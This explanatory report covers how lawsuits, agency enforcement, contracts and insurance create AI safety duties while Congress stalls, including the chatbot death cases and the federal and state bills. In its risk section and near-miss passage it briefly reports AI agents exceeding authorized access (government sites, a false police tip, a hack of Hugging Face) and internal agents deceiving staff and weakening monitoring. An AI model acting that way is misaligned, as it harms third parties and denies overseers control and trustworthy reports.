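# AI safety obligations from courts, government purchasing and insurance when legislatures stall

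## Stalled legislation and the law that already applies

An AI safety obligation is a company's duty to take precautions against harm from an AI system, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident to the authorities. Legislatures usually create such duties, but as of December 2026 the US Congress has created none for frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable level of their time), and it is unclear whether the next Congress will.

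Existing law already applies to developers, the companies that train AI models, and to deployers, the companies that use those models in products and services. A business that carelessly injures someone can owe damages, whatever it sells. A business that misleads its customers violates consumer protection statutes that predate chatbots. Government agencies can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't accept their safety terms, and insurers can refuse to cover one. None of this requires an AI-specific statute. President Donald Trump, who opposes new AI regulation, made much the same point in a September 2026 post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026): "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

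### Four channels

Injury suits are the oldest of the four. They rest on tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. The injured person or their family can sue without a regulator's permission. They must usually show that the company owed them a duty of care (the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others), that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. Judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable case by case. This allows old law to apply to new products, but a developer may not learn the standard until it has lost a case.

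Agencies can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general enforce general bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and they can compel a company to hand over documents. In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on recent security incidents and safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An enforcement case can end in an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, or in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct with penalties for breach. States have also sued OpenAI.

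A government buyer can write a requirement into a contract, and the requirement binds the vendor once it signs, without anyone first having to prove a case in court. Violating it is a breach of contract. A flow-down clause requires the main contractor to pass the requirement on to its suppliers, so it also reaches companies that never dealt with the government. But a developer can decline the business, and the buyer, who chooses the terms, may want fewer restrictions on a model.

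Insurance is the most private of the three channels. An insurer that covers a developer or deployer may require audits, testing or incident reports as a condition of the policy, and may charge more without them. It may also exclude AI risk from the policy, and then it has no reason to care how the company manages that risk. A developer rich enough to cover its own losses can go without insurance.

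### Duties before and after harm

A before-the-fact duty applies before any harm occurs, such as a rule that a company must test a drug before selling it. An after-the-fact duty can be enforced only once harm has occurred. Injury suits mostly enforce after-the-fact duties, while purchasing terms and insurers' conditions mostly impose before-the-fact ones. Agency enforcement falls in between, because an agency can act on a misleading safety claim before anyone gets hurt but usually needs some conduct to complain of.

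The difference is smaller in practice because companies look ahead. A developer that expects to pay for an injury next year has a reason to prevent it this year. That reason weakens as the developer's expectation of paying does, such as when victims can't trace their injury to the model or the loss far exceeds what the company owns. It disappears if the accident would be so severe that no court would survive to hear the case.

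Lawsuits over past harm can also directly create duties to prevent future harm. The best recent example is Meta's settlement over alleged harms to children. Four states took the company to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and eight days later 52 attorneys general announced the settlement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, limit teenagers' night-time access and daily use, verify ages, and let an independent auditor check its compliance. One would expect to find terms like these in a statute. However, the wider litigation against social media companies had been running since 2022, and a four-year wait is long given how quickly AI changes.

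### How the federal bills stalled

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which targeted state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also moved to restrict federal funds, such as those of a large broadband program, for states that did not follow a national policy, according to the summary in *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

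The pressure seems to have worked in Virginia, where bills on chatbots' interactions with minors and on the use of AI to judge insurance claims and treat mental illness stalled. Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) attributes this to the order. The Illinois legislature, however, passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by votes of 110–0 and 52–5 in late May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026).

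The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. Its March 2026 legislative framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That exception matters because state consumer protection suits are brought under general laws. Whether injury suits would also survive depends on how Congress words the law.

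Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried for a bargain. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which paired new federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on the development of models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the terms:

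- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before would have to publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The framework would have to cover models in use inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

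Safety groups objected to the bill's preemption of state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would set a federal ceiling on state legislation instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. The legal researchers at LawAI called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework to date, but said Congress should not pass it in that form. They wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

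In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft and covering audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It joined other AI bills awaiting action. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Not all of these were safety bills. The ten AI bills in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* include one on guidelines for federal data. On September 18, NPR reported that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the midterm elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

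Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a more ambitious Senate bill, which had no text yet. It would create a statutory duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the bill would override state AI laws and that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. John Kennedy wanted the companies themselves to control a "kill switch". He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window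 is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the session after them too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. On September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising internal controls and independent auditors.

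Most of the federal drafts call for published safety plans and outside checks, and use a threshold of roughly 50 casualties or $1 billion. They differ on what happens to state law, who does the testing, and whether anyone can stop a release. Anthropic faced these disputes in October, when its own draft bill leaked. The draft would preempt some state laws and let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created an imminent risk above a similar threshold. Lau and colleagues report that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained that this could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law. Anthropic said it would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. Calvin's complaint assumes that current law already offers some way to block a model, which several cases now in court will test.

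Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 3 elections, Newsweek reported the next morning (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). They take control in January 2027. By December 1, their margins were at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

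These majorities are large, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass most laws. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which at full attendance means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A federal safety statute is possible in 2027, especially after a bad enough accident, but Trump would probably have to be willing to sign it.

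### The statutes that do exist

AI safety legislation has stalled in Congress but not in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois bill would add yearly outside audits, which no earlier American AI legislation had required. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the June draft in Congress could preempt the frontier laws of all three states.

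California has continued to pass AI laws. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed bills that set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. That month he also signed Adam's Law, which requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols and undergo outside child safety audits.

The state frontier laws still leave a large gap because they are mainly about disclosure. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for violating that framework but not for promising too little in it. The act also does not give people injured by a model a new right to sue. General law therefore determines how much care is enough and who pays when care falls short.

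The European Union's AI Act requires more of developers. Those that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies, must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. But these duties cover models placed on the European market, so it is doubtful that they apply to a model used only in-house. The Act also has no scheme for compensating victims, which is left to national law. Italy adopted a decree on liability under the Act in September 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026).

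### Five kinds of risk

The gaps matter more for some dangers than for others. A channel that protects a teenager from a chatbot may do nothing about a stolen bioweapon recipe, so it helps to consider five kinds of risk separately.

1. Harm to individual users. A chatbot encourages a suicidal person, or gives medical advice that injures the one who follows it. There is an identifiable victim, a product and usually a record of the conversation.
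2. Criminal or terrorist misuse. Someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers or to make a pathogen. The developer is one step removed, and will say that the criminal is to blame.
3. Loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI agent acts outside the limits its operator set and the operator fails to stop it in time. In September and October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got into American and Australian government websites without authorization. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department site and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia. The damage so far has been slight.
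4. Dangers from models used only inside the laboratory. On October 20 OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring systems.
5. Society-wide catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

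The categories overlap. An agent that evades its monitors inside a laboratory is a danger from internal use, and also becomes a loss-of-control incident if staff notice too late. The federal drafts also set the threshold for "catastrophic" far below society-wide catastrophe. An accident that injures 51 people would count, and an ordinary court could handle the resulting claims. The general law is harder to apply to a model that no customer has used. There is no buyer to mislead or user to injure, and until something escapes, there may be nobody outside the company who knows enough to complain.

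## Injury suits against AI developers

Many of the injury suits against AI developers come from families of people who died after long conversations with a chatbot. One San Francisco court is coordinating 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided a chatbot death case. Judges have addressed these cases largely in rulings on motions to dismiss, in which the company argues that it should win even if every fact alleged in the complaint is true. If the judge denies the motion, the family can demand documents, question witnesses and try to prove its case, but the denial is not a finding that the company did anything wrong.

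### What the injured person must prove

A company that sells a product owes reasonable care to the people who use it. Liability is harder to establish when a user dies by suicide or attacks someone else, because people generally have no legal duty to stop another person from doing harm. There are exceptions for special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient, and for anyone who created the danger. Families who sue therefore argue that the company created the danger, while the company argues that it only failed to prevent it.

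In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must next prove breach, meaning that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently. Judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a crisis filter costs $1 million a year and would remove a 10% yearly chance of a $50 million loss. It prevents an expected loss of $5 million a year, so a company that does without it is careless under this test. Juries rarely see figures this precise, and nobody has a good estimate of P for a new model.

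Product liability turns on the product instead of the company's conduct. It often takes the form of strict liability, meaning liability for harm that does not depend on proof of carelessness. Courts use two main tests for a defective design:

- Consumer expectations: did the product fail to perform as safely as an ordinary user would expect?
- Risk and benefit: did the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, given the cost and drawbacks of a safer one?

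Plaintiffs in California can use either the risk-benefit test or the consumer expectations test. Under the risk-benefit test, once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. The consumer expectations test seems hard to apply to chatbots, since people have had only a few years to form expectations of them.

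A safer alternative design may be easier to find in an AI case than in a case about a ladder. Developers train and test many versions of a model before they release one, so the safer version may already exist on the company's servers, along with its test scores and emails about why the company didn't release it. Plaintiffs therefore want evaluation results, launch decisions and the instructions for how the model should handle talk of suicide. The company can answer that the safer version was less useful, since a chatbot that ends every conversation about death can't help a nursing student or a grieving widow.

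A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company didn't tell people about a risk it knew of or, in some states, could have known of from the science of the time. The plaintiff also has to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. Useful evidence includes internal research, user complaints and conversations that the company's systems flagged.

AI developers can also be sued for failing to warn people other than the user. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit against Google by the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina. She had talked about suicide with the company's AI for months, on a laptop her school had given her. The parents say she exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini model, often through a feature of Google Search, before the school told them. They accuse Google of adding AI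 to school products without giving parents and administrators fair warning. If they can prove it, the causal argument is fairly simple, because a parent who knows about the chatbot can take away the laptop.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury probably would not have happened without the company's wrong and that it was a foreseeable kind of result. This is fairly easy in some cases. One family says that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication and that she died as a result, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A doctor can compare the schedule with safe practice and testify about the effects of withdrawal.

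Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that these talks convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. That may be true, but it is much harder to prove than harm from a bad dosage table, because the defence can point to everything else in a teenager's life.

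Finally, the plaintiff must show damage, usually a death, an injury or a financial loss. The usual remedy is money. Courts can also punish the company with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, or issue an injunction ordering it to change the product. Few injury suits get that far, because companies tend to settle with individual plaintiffs.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months and fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he told the chatbot that he could come home to it right away. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

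Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead in May 2025. The company had argued that its app, Character.AI, was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and Conway cited failed suits over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff blamed a crash on the way the app distracted a driver. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

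Garcia objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also to design choices, namely the lack of age checks, the lack of tools for reporting problems, and the human mannerisms the company programmed into its characters. Conway's distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to the first two design complaints, since an age check, for example, works the same way whatever the chatbot says. The mannerisms are harder to classify. When a chatbot's text includes a stutter to make a character seem nervous, the design choice and the expression are the same words, and later courts will have trouble separating them.

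Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company owed a duty because its control over the app was like a hospital's custody of a patient. But she found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk. Releasing the app to the public was enough to create the risk. This part of the order seems to apply most widely, since its reasoning isn't specific to teenagers or companionship. A developer that releases a model knowing it helps people break into computers has also created a foreseeable risk.

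The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. Conway also allowed a claim that the company deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Google also remained a defendant, although it hadn't made or distributed the app. Garcia alleged that engineers built the underlying model at Google, that Google's internal research had revealed its dangers, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable both as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. She contrasted these services, which Google had tailored to one customer, with the social media accounts that Twitter offers to everyone. Her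 reasoning could also apply to companies that license a frontier model to a deployer or host one, but probably not to those that only sell generic cloud storage.

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. Character Technologies said that courts have repeatedly dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including claims that speech had led a minor to suicide, in a passage quoted in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she said it had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they are. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts to remove.

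FIRE, a free speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI argues that the judge erred and that such rulings would deter the development of generative AI. They have a point, because readers' right to receive a text does not obviously depend on how it was produced, and it would be odd if the government could ban a chatbot from criticizing the president.

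But calling the output speech would not end the case. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's philosophical musings resemble the encyclopedia, while its dosage schedule looks more like a chart.

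No higher court had to decide the issue, because Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early (Rinkerman, 2026, in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*), and the parties settled in January 2026. The settlement covered Garcia and several related cases, including one in Colorado, and its terms were not published. Conway's order letting Garcia proceed does not bind any other court. When it came out, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early plaintiff wins like this one might offer "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*), and the settlement left unresolved whether he was right.

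### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents say it became his confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. They sued for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and for wrongful death and unfair business practices.

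Much of their case rests on OpenAI's own records. They allege that the company's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversation, which bears on what the company knew. They also say that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse other requests, such as those for copyrighted text, which suggests that a firmer refusal was feasible. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that, before Adam's death, OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on suicide, from requiring the model to refuse such conversations to requiring it to keep talking. If the documents support this, they can point to OpenAI's earlier rules as the alternative design.

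In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and said that Adam had misused the product. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. It also invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

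OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked and that Adam got around them. The Raines can reply that the system recognized a crisis 100 times and continued the conversation, even though it had all the information it needed to stop. Their complaint asks for damages and for an injunction requiring age verification, parental controls, automatic endings to conversations about suicide methods, and audits by an independent monitor. Such an injunction would impose on one company the kind of safety rules a legislature might pass for the industry. As of early December 2026, the case does not appear to have reached a verdict. San Francisco has become the main venue for similar suits.

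### When a user harms someone else

Courts have long held that a deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and an injury, so the victim usually has a claim only against the criminal. The exception is for crimes that the careless person should have guarded against. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't avoid liability by blaming the thief, because hotels guard keys to prevent theft. A plaintiff suing an AI developer over a crime must therefore show that the crime was foreseeable and that, without the developer's wrongdoing, the criminal probably would not have tried or would not have succeeded.

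The largest test so far comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted that it had earlier banned her ChatGPT account over her conversations and that she evaded the ban by opening a second one. The victims' families say the company was negligent in not telling the police.

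Seven families sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and school staff and students filed 30 more suits in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

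These plaintiffs have better evidence of foreseeability than most, since OpenAI had worried enough about this user to ban her. The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist has a professional relationship with a few dozen patients and knows them well, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and reviews a tiny share of their conversations. Federal privacy law allows a company to alert the authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. If the families win, companies will have something like a duty to do so under negligence law.

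Causation is still hard to prove. The families must show what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them in 2025, and that this would probably have prevented an attack months later. That depends on the decisions of officers, doctors and school officials, none of whom worked for OpenAI.

The company has used this to argue that the cases belong in Canada. In a motion summarized in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), it says much of the causation evidence is in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. The argument is reasonable, but moving the cases would probably also reduce the damages the company might have to pay. Canada's supreme court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap, which rises with inflation, is now above C$400,000.

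In December, a judge hearing the cases in California ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not given compelling reasons for secrecy and rejected an argument based on privacy law, but she kept advice on tactics and weapons sealed (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not settle whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

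OpenAI has a stronger defence when it knew less about the threat. A woman who sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The contrast with Tumbler Ridge suggests a bad incentive. If a company owes a duty only when its staff have noticed a threat, it can reduce its liability by monitoring conversations less. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful company would have noticed, but a strict version of that rule would push developers to read more private conversations and report more harmless people to the police.

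In the North Carolina poisoning case, James Gates sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife Cheryl make a detailed plan to kill him, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026). Gates says he fell violently ill in 2025 and months later found a note in her handwriting with a list of substances and doses and a reminder to clear her conversations. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement.

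Gates can still win the civil suit even though the criminal charges were dropped, because he needs to show only that his account is more likely true than not. But he has to prove a poisoning that prosecutors thought they couldn't, and then prove that ChatGPT made a difference. OpenAI can argue that anyone can look up poisons in a library. Gates's answer is that ChatGPT, unlike a library book, also acted as an "echo chamber" for his wife's mistrust of him.

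If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, a court would also have to ask whether they needed the model to do it. Frontier developers already test whether their models help a novice more than an internet search does, in order to decide whether a model is safe to release. A plaintiff could use the results to show that the attacker needed the model. A developer that found its model helped substantially and released it anyway would have difficulty defending itself before a jury.

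One conversation can also injure both the user and a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, and hers sued in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case despite its overlap with the state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He thought the claims differed enough that the two cases could have different outcomes, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

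### Section 230, user misconduct and terms of service

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This is why people generally sue the author of a defamatory post and not the website. Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT's answers can argue that its developer is the provider, because the statute's definition covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information, and the developer trains the model that produces every word. Developers can respond that the words derive from the user's prompts and from other people's writing in the training data, but most human writing has similar sources.

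The Section 230 defence is stronger for an AI search tool that quotes a web page than for one that summarizes ten pages in its own words. Plaintiffs can also avoid it by suing over a product feature instead of the content. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour. Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about Snap's own design. No appeals court appears to have decided how the statute applies to text that a model generates.

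User misconduct is a more serious defence, but usually a partial one. In California, a jury that blames the victim for 40% of the harm cuts the damages by 40%. Since 2023, Florida has barred most plaintiffs who are more than half at fault from recovering damages. Misuse can defeat a product claim entirely if the company could not have foreseen it. That is hard to argue about suicidal users, because developers write policies for such users and train classifiers to detect them.

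Terms of service give AI developers limited protection against injury suits. A minor can usually get out of a contract, a Californian company cannot use one to excuse its own gross negligence, and a user's agreement does not bind the people that user injures, such as the children shot at school in Tumbler Ridge. The terms still matter as evidence. A clear ban on a use helps to show that the company warned against it, but a company that bans children without trying to check users' ages has also shown that it knew of the danger.

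### The social media trials

Lawsuits over addictive social media have tested the distinction between design and content for longer than suits against AI developers, and have done so before juries. The companies argued that the harm came from what other users posted, which would bring it under Section 230. The plaintiffs blamed endless feeds, notifications and weak age checks. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some of these features were enough like physical goods to support product liability claims, a ruling that Conway cited in Garcia. That year, a state judge in Los Angeles ruled that such features were not products but let negligence claims over them proceed.

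The Los Angeles cases reached a jury first. In March 2026, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. Both companies said they would appeal. The sum is trivial for them, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Meta settled with the states in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the settlement may have made attorneys general more eager to sue Big Tech, and that many claims in eight new state suits against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

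The verdict shows chatbot plaintiffs that a jury can separate a harmful design from harmful content, and can find that the design was a substantial factor in a young person's illness even when there were other causes. Their case is easier in some ways, because Meta could blame the people who wrote the posts, while a chatbot developer's own model wrote the messages, and a complete log often survives. But a family that complains about a chatbot's words faces the First Amendment more directly than a social media plaintiff, who can attack notifications without mentioning what any post said. The safest claims for these families are therefore about missing age checks and parental controls. Those claims are also the furthest from frontier risks, because verifying ages does nothing to stop an adult who wants a pathogen.

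### What companies changed after being sued

Developers have changed their products a good deal since the first suits. Almost none of this came from a judge.

| Change | Date | Why the company had to do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | It didn't; voluntary, a month after the Raine suit |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | November 2025 | It didn't; voluntary, with several suits pending |
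| Character.AI and Google settle with families | January 2026 | Settlement; terms not public |
| OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact for a crisis | May 2026 | It didn't; voluntary |
| Meta agrees to limit teenagers' use and accept an auditor | August 2026 | Settlement with states, not with injured users |
| Google turns AI tools off by default for school accounts | November 2026 | It didn't; voluntary |
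| OpenAI must let the Tumbler Ridge chats become public | December 2026 | Court order, on disclosure only |

No court appears to have ordered a developer to redesign a chatbot in an injury suit, and it is hard to say how much the suits contributed to developers' voluntary changes. Rinkerman attributes OpenAI's trusted-contact feature partly to the issue of users harming themselves, but he also notes that the FTC had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. Love writes that Google acted amid heavy criticism from parents and schools, and that schools that turn Google Search back on will have to accept its AI features too. The timing of OpenAI's parental controls more strongly suggests a suit's influence, since the company announced its plans for them within days of the Raine suit.

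Rules of evidence make such changes less risky for the company. In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was careless. California's similar rule covers negligence claims but not strict liability claims. This difference matters because so many of the suits are in San Francisco.

Voluntary changes are a weak safeguard because the company can undo them. In October 2025, weeks after the parental controls arrived, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had become too restrictive over mental health and that the company would relax the limits for most adults. He said that new tools made this safe, and he may have been right, but no auditor had to confirm it. Outsiders cannot even tell whether the Garcia settlement required any safety measures.

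### Near misses

Injury suits work best when a particular person suffers a specific harm and a record ties it to the model. This covers much of the danger to individual users, some criminal misuse, and potentially loss-of-control incidents with a victim. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got out of control during a security test and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, which could presumably sue for the cost of cleaning up.

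But that was one of 80 known incidents, according to a statement by California's attorney general quoted in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Jones, 2026). Many near misses leave nobody with a loss big enough to justify hiring a lawyer, and courts generally don't award damages to people who were only exposed to a risk, however large. California is instead suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which don't require an injured person to come forward.

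An engineer who switches off a runaway AI agent a minute before it reaches a hospital's network prevents both the injury and the lawsuit, even though the company may have been just as careless as if no one had stopped the agent.

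## Consumer protection enforcement by federal and state agencies

A consumer protection agency can act before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and every state has a similar statute. An agency suing a developer must show a misleading claim to prove deception, or actual or likely harm to prove unfairness.

### The deception test

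The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It must show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who were acting reasonably would have been misled. If the company aimed the product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.
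3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

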